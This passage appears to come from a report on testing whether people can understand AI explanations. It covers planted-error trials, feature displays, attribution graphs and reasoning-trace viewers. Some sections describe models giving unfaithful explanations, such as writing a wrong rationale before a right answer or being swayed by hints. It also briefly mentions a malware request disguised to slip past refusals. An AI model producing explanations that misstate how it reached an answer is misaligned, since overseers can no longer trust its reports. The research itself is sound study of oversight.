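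Vasconcelos and colleagues drew the paths themselves, which guaranteed that mistakes would be visible. A real system may give a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a wrong answer, and even a reader who checks it carefully may then find nothing wrong.

A chart of attribution scores is more like the highlighted reviews than the mazes. If the model wrongly declines a good applicant, a faithful chart can look just like one for a correct decision. The designer can make some mistakes easier to catch by putting evidence beside the bars. For example, the chart could show the £6,000 the clerk typed and the £600 on the applicant's bank statement next to the bar for existing debt. The officer could then spot the error in a second or two without opening another file. This wouldn't help if the model misjudged an applicant whose details were all correct.

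### Finding out whether anyone is looking

A very short viewing time is the easiest warning sign to measure. Bansal and colleagues excluded people who typically spent less than 2 seconds on a review or 3 seconds on a logic question. Most people needed about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a question, so those limits catch only people who aren't reading at all. To set a more useful limit for a new display, a tester can time a few colleagues while they work out what each bar means, then look for users who take far less time. The timer should run only while the explanation is visible. A long viewing time is weak evidence that an officer examined the explanation, because they may have been on the phone.

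A better sign is how often people agree with the AI when the tester has planted an error. If officers accept bad decisions about as often as good ones, they aren't examining the cases in a way that helps. Two kinds of planted error answer different questions:

- An error in the case, such as debt payments with an extra zero, shows whether officers catch bad decisions.
- An error in the explanation, such as bars copied from another applicant, shows whether officers use the explanation. If they agree with the model just as often when the bars belong to someone else, the bars probably aren't affecting their decisions.

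Suppose 40 officers each judge 30 old applications, six of which contain a planted error that should make them reject the model's decision. They accept its decision on 93% of the sound applications and 90% of the faulty ones (216 of 240). The 3-point gap suggests that the officers hardly noticed the errors.

The comparison is fairer if each application has a sound version and a faulty version. Half the officers see each version, so a difference in agreement can't come from some applicants being easier to judge. As with any test of an explanation, another group should do the same task without the explanation.

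The maze experiments are a useful model for the rest of the trial. Participants first practised with feedback, including on some of the AI's mistakes. In the main test, the mistakes came at random positions and in mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so participants couldn't guess where they would appear. Participants also received no feedback during the main test, which kept their opinion of the AI from changing. Withholding feedback suits a trial with loan officers, who rarely learn quickly whether a decision was right.

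Planted errors should resemble real ones. Buçinca and colleagues' AI erred by failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a photograph, which is a believable mistake for an image system. Kaur and colleagues changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. They waited until the end to ask participants how likely the data was to contain missing values or duplicated variables. Testers should do the same, because such questions reveal what to look for.

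In the experiments with meals, mazes, reviews and logic questions, the AI was wrong on 16% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. That is probably far more often than a bank would accept. People who keep seeing mistakes become more watchful, so officers in a trial may catch errors that they would miss at work. Planting fewer errors makes the trial more realistic but requires more officers or more applications. The bank should use copies of closed applications so that no planted error affects a real applicant.

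The trial should include obvious and subtle errors, because missing each kind calls for a different remedy. If officers miss an applicant whose debt payments are nearly twice their income, they probably aren't reading the explanation, and the bank could try making them decide before they see the score. If they catch that applicant but miss someone whose income is £3,000 too high, they are reading it but can't easily spot the error, so the display needs to put the evidence closer to the income figure.

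## Showing what happens inside a network

A chart of input attributions shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. For example, if a lending model has learned to give lower scores to applicants in occupations held mostly by women, the chart shows only that occupation mattered. A developer who suspects this has to look inside the network for something that responds to those occupations as a group.

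Researchers have tested how well people can read single internal features like this one, but they have done much less testing of the diagrams that join many features together.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons, the units of a network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually even though they are the obvious thing to examine. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps to represent several concepts.

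Suppose an image classifier uses two neurons to represent three things. Stripes raise only neuron A, to a level of 1. Water raises only neuron B, also to 1. Wheels raise both to 0.7. Someone watching neuron A alone can't be sure whether it is responding to stripes or wheels, but can usually tell by checking neuron B's level as well.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to make this separation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) explains how it differs from an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The sparse version has a middle layer much wider than the layers of the network under study. Its training penalises activity in that layer, so it learns to rebuild each input from only a few units, which are the features.

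If both neurons in the example are at 0.7, the autoencoder could rebuild the two numbers exactly from either wheels at a strength of 1 or stripes and water at 0.7 each. The total activity is 1 for wheels and 1.4 for stripes and water, so the penalty favours wheels. Choosing wheels is usually right if stripes and water seldom appear together, but it is wrong for a photograph of faint stripes beside water.

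The features a reader sees therefore depend partly on the autoencoder. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained a second autoencoder for each of six image models, from a different random start. Depending on the model, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second set. A reader could therefore correctly understand a feature that another run of the same method would not find.

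Features may also be narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes with "during". No single feature was active for all twelve. A related problem is telling features on similar themes apart, which Ronge and colleagues found difficult when they used an open model, Llama 3.1, to repeat some of Anthropic's earlier work. They could change the model's output by strengthening a feature, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

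### Reading one feature

A feature doesn't come with a name, so a display has to give the reader enough evidence to work one out. For image models, Colin and colleagues used three kinds of evidence:

- a synthetic image, which a computer generates to activate the feature as strongly as possible
- nine real photographs that activate it strongly
- a heat map for each photograph, showing where the feature responds.

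That makes 19 pictures for one feature. The synthetic image often looks strange, and the experiment's instructions to participants included a warning about this. The photographs are easier to recognise, but each contains many things besides the one that matters, and the heat maps help narrow down which one that is.

For language models, the usual display of a feature is a list of text snippets with highlights on the words where it was active. Ameisen and colleagues include snippets that activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly, and the words it makes more or less likely to come next. The weak examples are worth reading because a feature can respond to one clear thing when strongly active and to a mixture of things when weakly active.

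Even experts misread these displays. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from text snippets, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The snippets fit both labels. The researchers corrected the mistake by checking the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They couldn't do the same for a feature such as one for refusing a request, because nobody can list every sentence that might activate it.

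### A test that people could pass by elimination

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard test of such displays in 2021. Participants saw images that strongly activated a neuron and images that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. This is a form of forward simulation in which participants predict a neuron's activity. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used the test on 80 units from each of nine models and concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

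Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could answer without knowing what the neuron responds to. In one trial, it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common, but the other images made it obvious that the neuron didn't respond to corn, so a participant could rule out one of the new images and pick the other.

To find out how much this mattered, they repeated the test with two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000). These images reveal almost nothing about the neuron, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

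| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues' score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | about 26 |

ResNet-50 had been ahead by 3 points. Once each model's score is compared with its own baseline, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead.

Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead of ResNet-50, but this reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. If the gain from the informative images is instead measured as a share of the possible improvement, the two models are nearly equal, with 23 of 40 points (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%) for ViT-B/32. The baselines are also uncertain, since each participant gave about 40 answers and the published confidence intervals treat the answers as independent. If answers from one person had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals would be about 2.2 times as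 wide. ResNet-50's baseline of 60.0% would still be clearly above chance, but ViT-B/32's 53.6% might not be. So the original 3-point lead was no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it isn't clear that ViT-B/32 is easier either.

Anyone testing a feature display can borrow this check. It takes one extra group, which sees the same questions with uninformative examples.

### Where a feature responds and what it means

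Colin and colleagues' main study replaced the two-image choice with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. In the "where" task, participants studied a feature's display and then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature would respond. In the "what" task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

They recruited about 440 people online and analysed 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. To choose the features, they took 559 photographs of different kinds of thing and, for each model, found the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph, so the test covered features that affected the models' decisions. They tested many features because a pilot had shown that this gives a more stable score for a model than collecting more answers about each feature.

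Scoring a click is harder than it sounds, because some features respond to a small spot and others to half the picture. The formula uses two numbers from the heat map of the new photograph. One is p, the share of the map that is cooler than the spot the participant clicked. The other is m, the share that is cooler than the map's average heat. If the click is warmer than average,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m).

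If it is cooler, the score is 0.5 × p / m. Suppose the average heat is at m = 0.6 and the participant clicks on a spot at p = 0.9. The score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

The 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level is the score for clicking a spot of average heat. Random clicks would score slightly lower here, averaging 0.45, because 60% would land on a cooler spot, scoring 0.25 on average, and 40% on a warmer one, scoring 0.75 on average. For a very focused feature, with m at 0.9, random clicks would average only 0.30.

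The table gives each model's score, with the "where" scores multiplied by 100. Plausibility is how well participants' descriptions matched the images that activated the feature, and agreement is how similar different people's descriptions were. Other AI models calculated both.

| Model | How it learned | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
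| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The bottom four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. People found these models' features harder to locate and describe than those of ViT-B, a similar-sized supervised model (one trained on labelled photographs).

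The size of the gap depends on the heat-map method, because heat maps are themselves estimates. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP also moved ahead of the smaller supervised model. The evidence that SigLIP and DINOv2 do worse is stronger, since they came last with both methods.

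Participants could also get a high "where" score without understanding the feature. A feature that helps a model recognise a turtle often responds somewhere on the turtle, so a participant who always clicked on the main object might do well. The instructions did say that the feature might not concern the main object. The uninformative-examples check would show how well people can score without the display.

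Participants' confidence was again a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently. Confidence scores varied only from 3.38 to 3.68 across models, but a developer who asked people which model they understood best would have chosen one of those they understood least.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how interpretable a model's features were and how well it classified images, outlined objects or told one object from another. But with six models, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. The "where" scores correlated at −0.48 with classification accuracy, so more capable models might well be somewhat harder to interpret. The study gives no grounds for assuming that a more capable model will have more interpretable features.

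The focus of a feature's activity was a better predictor. Models whose features responded to small regions scored higher on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 for the "where" task. The scoring formula can't explain this, because it gives random clicks lower scores on focused features. People can point to the part of an object that a focused feature responds to, but when a feature covers half the scene, they have to guess what the regions have in common. DINOv3's training encourages focused features, and people located its features more accurately than those of its predecessor, DINOv2.

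### How researchers build an attribution graph

A developer who can read single features still doesn't know how they combine to produce an answer. Attribution graphs are an attempt to show this for language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" in the earlier Dallas example by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by recalling a memorised sentence.

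They began by building a replacement model, a copy of the language model with some of its parts replaced by more readable ones. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the neurons with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for any one word.

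The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a set of activity levels from those same levels, whereas a transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, so it has to imitate what the block does. Some evidence suggests that this works better. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model with specialised neurons that could serve as the true features for comparison. The features that a transcoder found were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those from a sparse autoencoder. This result comes from one five-layer model designed to be easy to analyse.

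In tests on a smaller language model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest words. To explain how the original handles a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the replacement by copying the original's attention and adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the same output as the original, so the match doesn't show that both reach the answer in the same way.

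The graph shows this corrected version. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Its edges are arrows showing how much one node directly raises or lowers another. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the bars in a waterfall chart add up to an applicant's score.

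Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node influences the answer through every path and removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least. Ameisen and colleagues show how much pruning reduces the graph's completeness for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the influence on the important nodes that the remaining features account for.

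| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes three-quarters of them with a loss of 0.17, but 55 is still far more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

Researchers deal with this by grouping nodes by hand. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with a D, so the researchers put all three in one box. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered every case they needed. *ADAG* (2026) has since tried to automate more of the process by having language models describe the groups.

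For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram has only a few boxes. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also leads directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to have used reasoning and memory together.

Such a diagram is easy to read because someone has already named every feature, grouped related ones and left out whatever seemed uninteresting. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams subjective simplifications. The choice of transcoder also affects what the diagram shows. Features in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder can act on several later layers at once, which shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 in one example. In a similar prompt about Copenhagen, the transcoder also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. If the original model uses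 that chain, the graph is easier to read there but less faithful to the model.

### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes a replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the names or groups to fit the results.

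When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. Both results fit the diagram. To change the answer to Sacramento, they swapped in California features from a second graph, built from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Some similar swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

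These tests are easier to pass than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried different layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The way they made the changes also guaranteed some of the effects on other features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the method can't guarantee.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They switched features off, measured how other features changed, and found a correlation of 0.72 between these effects and the ones the graphs predicted. The predictions were reasonably good for the layers just after a change and much worse many layers later. Readers can therefore trust a single arrow more than a long chain of them.

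### When the graph misses the story

The Dallas example is a success that the researchers chose to publish. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure, and a reader who doesn't know about them could badly misread a graph.

One limitation comes from copying the original model's attention instead of explaining it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, and it chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the correct option in a list. Even someone who read every arrow correctly would not learn how the model identified 1945 as the correct option, because that step happened in the attention layers.

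Error terms can also hide the cause of a model's response. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, which have no incoming arrows and no meaning a person can read. Nobody could trace where the refusal came from, though the graph does make this failure visible.

The hardest gap to notice in these graphs is a suppressed feature, because the graphs show only active ones. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name switches them off. If a half-familiar name switches them off by mistake, the model may invent an answer, and the graph will omit the most important part of the explanation. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person called Michael Batkin. A reader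 who wants to know why a model failed to do something can compare its graph with one from a similar prompt where the model succeeded.

### Interactive viewers

A full graph is too large to take in, so researchers read it in an interactive viewer. Anthropic's viewer starts from the pruned graph. Pointing at or clicking on a node shows its text snippets and connections, and readers can follow a path backwards from the answer. They can also collect nodes in a smaller graph and combine them into labelled boxes. The smaller graph keeps their findings on screen, so they have less to remember.

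In May 2025 Anthropic released a version for openly available models on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate, annotate and share graphs. Users can also change a feature's value and see how the output changes. For example, they can suppress "Texas" and see within moments whether they had understood the arrow correctly. This kind of feedback helped plant operators learn how their plant worked.

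In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer another viewer that lets users group features into clusters, draw connections between the clusters and change a whole cluster at once. They built it mainly to be simpler and easier to extend than Neuronpedia's.

Using the viewers still takes a lot of effort. Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs is fairly complex and takes time to learn, and they wrote their paper so that readers could do without it. There is therefore little between the handful of boxes that readers see and the hundreds of nodes that the team sees. A middle view would suit a developer who wants to check one claim. Clicking on the "Texas" box, for example, would open only the features inside it and the arrows that enter or leave it.

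### Hours for a few dozen words

In March 2025 Anthropic said that understanding one of these graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The result is still partial and may include artefacts.

The time needed to audit an answer grows quickly with its length because each graph explains only one output word. If a graph takes three hours, examining every word of a 100-word answer would take 300 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Neighbouring words may share much of the same mechanism, which would save some time, but longer prompts produce larger graphs. For now, an auditor has to choose a few words that matter, such as the "yes" or "no" in an answer.

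Anthropic's estimate predates the newer tools, and it isn't clear how much time those tools save. Draye and colleagues still say that graphs quickly reach hundreds of nodes and are hard to analyse in practice.

### Nobody seems to have tested the readers

All the experiments on attribution graphs described here test whether the graph is faithful to the model. We found no controlled test of whether people read the graphs correctly, though one may exist. The closest is a user study in *ConceptViz* (2025), in which 12 participants tried a viewer for sparse-autoencoder features rather than attribution graphs. All were computer science students who had already taken part in research on language models, so the study can't show how an auditor or an ordinary developer would manage with such a tool.

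The main evidence that people can read these graphs is therefore that the graphs' inventors have used them to make discoveries. This is real evidence, because the inventors often correctly predicted what changing a feature would do. But they built the tools and chose the prompts, and they still mislabelled arithmetic features.

A proper test would take fairly little work, because researchers have already changed features in many prompts and recorded the results. Participants could predict the model's output after such a change. One group would study the graph in the full viewer, another would study the simplified diagram, and a third would see only the prompt and the model's original answer.

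The third group matters because people can answer many of the questions from general knowledge. Anyone told that a researcher replaced Texas with California will guess Sacramento without seeing a graph. Arithmetic questions work better. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. A reader who learned that pattern would expect suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 to give 92, from adding 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

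Someone who predicts 92 may have read the graph correctly, because it doesn't contain enough detail to predict 91. The tester should therefore also ask what the graph shows, such as which features lead to the last digit.

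## Making long reasoning texts readable

Unlike an attribution graph, reasoning text is in plain sentences, but it can be very long. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, cite a measurement of one small reasoning model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens on average for each maths question. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. At the reading speed used earlier, 238 words a minute, such a text takes

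15,000 × 0.75 ÷ 238 ≈ 47 minutes.

Suppose the bank replaces its small network with a language model that reads whole applications and writes out its reasoning. A loan officer with two minutes per case could read about 4% of that reasoning. Reading the first 4% wouldn't help much, because these texts usually begin by restating the question.

### Splitting, labelling and summarising

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a system that turns a reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, into an interactive diagram. A program first splits the text into numbered steps at every line break. A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorts the steps into four phases that always come in the same order.

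| Phase | What the model writes | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | The question and goal in its own words | "I need to find" |
| Initial solution | A breakdown of the problem and a first answer | "First, I should" |
| Refinement and verification | Checks, corrections and other methods | "Wait" |
| Final answer | How sure it is, and the answer | "So, the final answer is" |

Within each phase, the second model groups neighbouring steps under narrower labels, such as "try alternative", and writes a short summary of each group. It identifies the steps only by number, and the program puts the original sentences back in. The second model can write a wrong summary, but it can't alter the text readers see when they open a group.

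A label can mislead even when the second model follows its instructions. In one worked example, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that a girl needs another $5 for a wallet, recalculates and gets $5 again. ReTrace labels the second calculation "Correction", because the instructions define that word broadly enough to include checking. Someone who reads only the label will probably think DeepSeek-R1 found a mistake.

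ReTrace has two layouts. One fills the screen with four blocks, one for each phase, and clicking on a block opens the groups inside it and then the original sentences. The blocks start at the same size, so a phase of three steps looks as important as one of sixty. A separate bar chart corrects this by showing each phase's share of the steps. The other layout is a left-to-right timeline in which each phase's length is proportional to its share of the steps. This makes the order and proportions clearer, but short phases can be easy to miss.

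### What 18 readers gained

In Felder and colleagues' trial, 18 people each read three reasoning texts, one as plain text and one in each of the two layouts. The texts dealt with a maths word problem, a question about a history passage and a logic puzzle. Two researchers graded participants' summaries of the model's strategy without knowing which display each summary was based on. The table gives medians, except in the two rows that count people.

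| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline | Statistically clear difference from plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None reported |
| Error in estimating the share of verification, in percentage points | 14.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Blocks only |
| Found where the model became confident (of 18 people) | 11 | 13 | 8 | None reported |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right (of 18 people) | 17 | 17 | 16 | None reported |
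| Ease (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 | Timeline only |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 | Blocks only |

The most impressive difference is the least informative, because both layouts displayed the share of verification. The true shares were 65.3%, 88.3% and 45.5%. Anyone who copied the displayed figure and rounded it to a whole number would have been off by 0.3 percentage points on two of the three texts, which matches the median error. People with the plain text had to estimate the share from memory or by counting. Printing the figure above the plain text would probably have helped them just as much.

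The better summaries are also weak evidence of understanding, because both layouts displayed a summary of every phase, and participants could reuse its wording without following the reasoning. A stronger comparison would give one group the plain text with the same summaries above it, to separate the benefit of the layout from that of the summaries.

The trial also can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch mistakes, since nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with the plain text. One problem only required adding 48 and half of 48. The trial doesn't show how the layouts work on full-length texts either. Each session lasted about an hour, including a tutorial, three texts and an interview, so the texts must have been much shorter than 15,000 tokens or participants must have left most of them unread.

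There is stronger evidence that the layouts make reading feel easier, although each layout was clearly ahead on only one of the two measures. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to the plain text. One participant compared the plain text to a book without chapters. The layouts didn't clearly save time, perhaps because people spent time exploring the display.

### The texts that people rate highest

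A designer could skip the diagram and give readers a shorter text. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning texts from 1 to 5. The questions were about employment records, such as where else someone worked while employed at a certain university. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of text:

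- the raw text from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of it in under 100 words, written by the language model GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, with the raw text and answer in front of it
- a rule-built text, in which a simple program named the type of question and the fact that answered it.

| Average rating | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
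| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.65, so they are almost certainly averages. Raw texts did clearly worse than the other three on every rating of how easy the reasoning was to follow. The workload ratings are harder to interpret, because the gap in mental demand between raw texts and summaries is nearly two points on a five-point scale, yet Bhambri and colleagues report that it isn't statistically significant.

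All of these ratings measure perceived understanding, and two of them show that it can be a poor guide to actual understanding. People who read the summaries reported few gaps, but they had never seen the raw text and couldn't know what the summary left out. Participants also rated the rule-built text as the most helpful for understanding the model, even though a program, not a language model, had assembled it from the facts and the correct answer.

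Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on each kind of text, and three of the four answered most accurately after training on the raw texts, which people found hardest to read. A developer who shortens reasoning texts for readers may lose some of that training benefit, which is a reason to keep the raw text for the model and write a separate version for people.

A text can be useful in training even when it is wrong. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on rule-built texts that named the wrong type of question and the wrong fact, each followed by the right answer. The model then answered 63.9% of new employment questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct texts and 60.3% after training on answers alone. Wrong texts have no general advantage, since correct texts worked better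 on a set of web-search questions (26.3% against 20.3%). But a model can learn to write a wrong explanation and then give the right answer, which is a problem for anyone who reads the text to learn where the answer came from.

### Can readers tell which sentence mattered?

Readers of a reasoning text form an idea of which sentences led to which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether that idea matches what the model did. They removed one sentence from a text and had the model regenerate a later one. The model always chose its most likely next word, so any change came from the removal. If the new sentence had a very different meaning from the original, they concluded that the model had depended on the removed sentence. They used an AI judge to compare the meanings and discarded borderline cases.

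Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read a text up to a target sentence and had to pick which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the model continued the text without the correct sentence.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

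- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, even though B contains the fact that the target sentence repeats. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because it could get the figure from the problem itself, but without C, it began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

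On average, participants got 29% of the 50 questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a science background, more education or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question.

Participants scored much higher on texts from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on texts from Qwen-3 (20.9%), a difference the overall average doesn't show. They had some idea of how sentences depended on each other in the DeepSeek-R1 texts, but did worse than guessing on the Qwen-3 texts. Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, which is too strong for the DeepSeek-R1 texts.

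Taking a majority vote helped a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the first version of the paper reports 42% correct in the abstract and 40% in the results. The 42% figure isn't possible, because 10 right answers out of 25 make 40% and 11 make 44%. The most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions. Guessing would get 20 or more right only about once in 70 attempts, so the group as a whole probably knew something, but a display can't rely on a method that is wrong more often than right.

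### Is the test only measuring wording?

Removing a sentence might show only that the model is sensitive to wording, and several of the published questions support this objection. Without sentence C, the model approaches the sprint problem differently, but nothing suggests that it would reach an answer other than 540 metres. In a question about discounted drinking glasses, the model works out the total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on "Okay, let's see", the first words of the text, 17 sentences earlier. Without those words, the model went straight on to state the total.

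Making the model always choose its most likely word adds to the problem. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of writing one sentence next and a 49% chance of writing another. If a removal shifts these figures by two points, the model writes the second sentence instead, and the test counts this small shift as full dependence.

So the 29% shows that people can't tell what makes a model write one sentence rather than another, not that they misunderstand why it reaches its answer. That is still a problem for readers, who assume that each sentence follows from the facts and inferences before it. In these texts, a filler phrase can determine what comes next, while removing the sentence with the relevant fact can have no effect.

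### Measuring a step by rerunning the model

A test that avoids most of these problems would measure a step's effect on the final answer and run the model many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) did this for small Qwen3 models on maths problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They cut a reasoning text off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached the original answer, then repeated this with the step included. The step's importance is the difference between the two rates.

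In a text about a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly. This step didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. Later it checks the coordinates of point A and finds a wrong sign. That step raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

The wording of the two steps doesn't show that only one of them mattered. ReTrace would probably put both under refinement and verification and count them equally in the share it prints. A large share of verification therefore shows that the model wrote a lot about checking, but not that the checks affected the answer.

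With 50 runs, each percentage can easily be 14 points too high or too low. Du and colleagues therefore looked for changes that lasted over many steps, and called a step consequential only if they were 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 points. In texts from the smallest model, only 1.8% of steps met this standard with the longer reasoning mode switched off, and the share was lower with it switched on.

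If a reading aid could point to those few steps, it would save readers a lot of time. Du and colleagues tested whether AI judges could find them from the text alone. A judge scores higher the closer to the top it ranks the consequential steps. Random ranking scores about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the measurements of importance are uncertain. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum. Judges trained on examples with measured importance scored 0.28 to 0.30 on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but 0.065 to 0.10 on texts that ended in a right one.

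Even the higher scores may come partly from a shortcut. When the models got a problem wrong, they often seemed to make up an answer at the end, so a judge could do fairly well by flagging the sentence that gave the answer.

These judges were language models, and Du and colleagues tested no human readers. A mathematician might recognise the discovery of the wrong sign as the turning point. But even after seeing many examples of steps that mattered, the trained judges missed most such steps in successful solutions, so designers shouldn't assume, without testing, that people can find them.

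The method can also measure no importance for a necessary step, because the model would almost certainly write the step again if it were missing. In the lending case, the model might convert debt payments of £600 a month into £7,200 a year. The decision may depend on that calculation, but if the model nearly always does it correctly, the chance of the final answer is the same before and after the step.

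### When the answer comes first

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model 100 personal stories and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Most readers had thought so. The model said the writer was not in the wrong 95% of the time when the prompt included a hint suggesting that answer, and 37% of the time without the hint.

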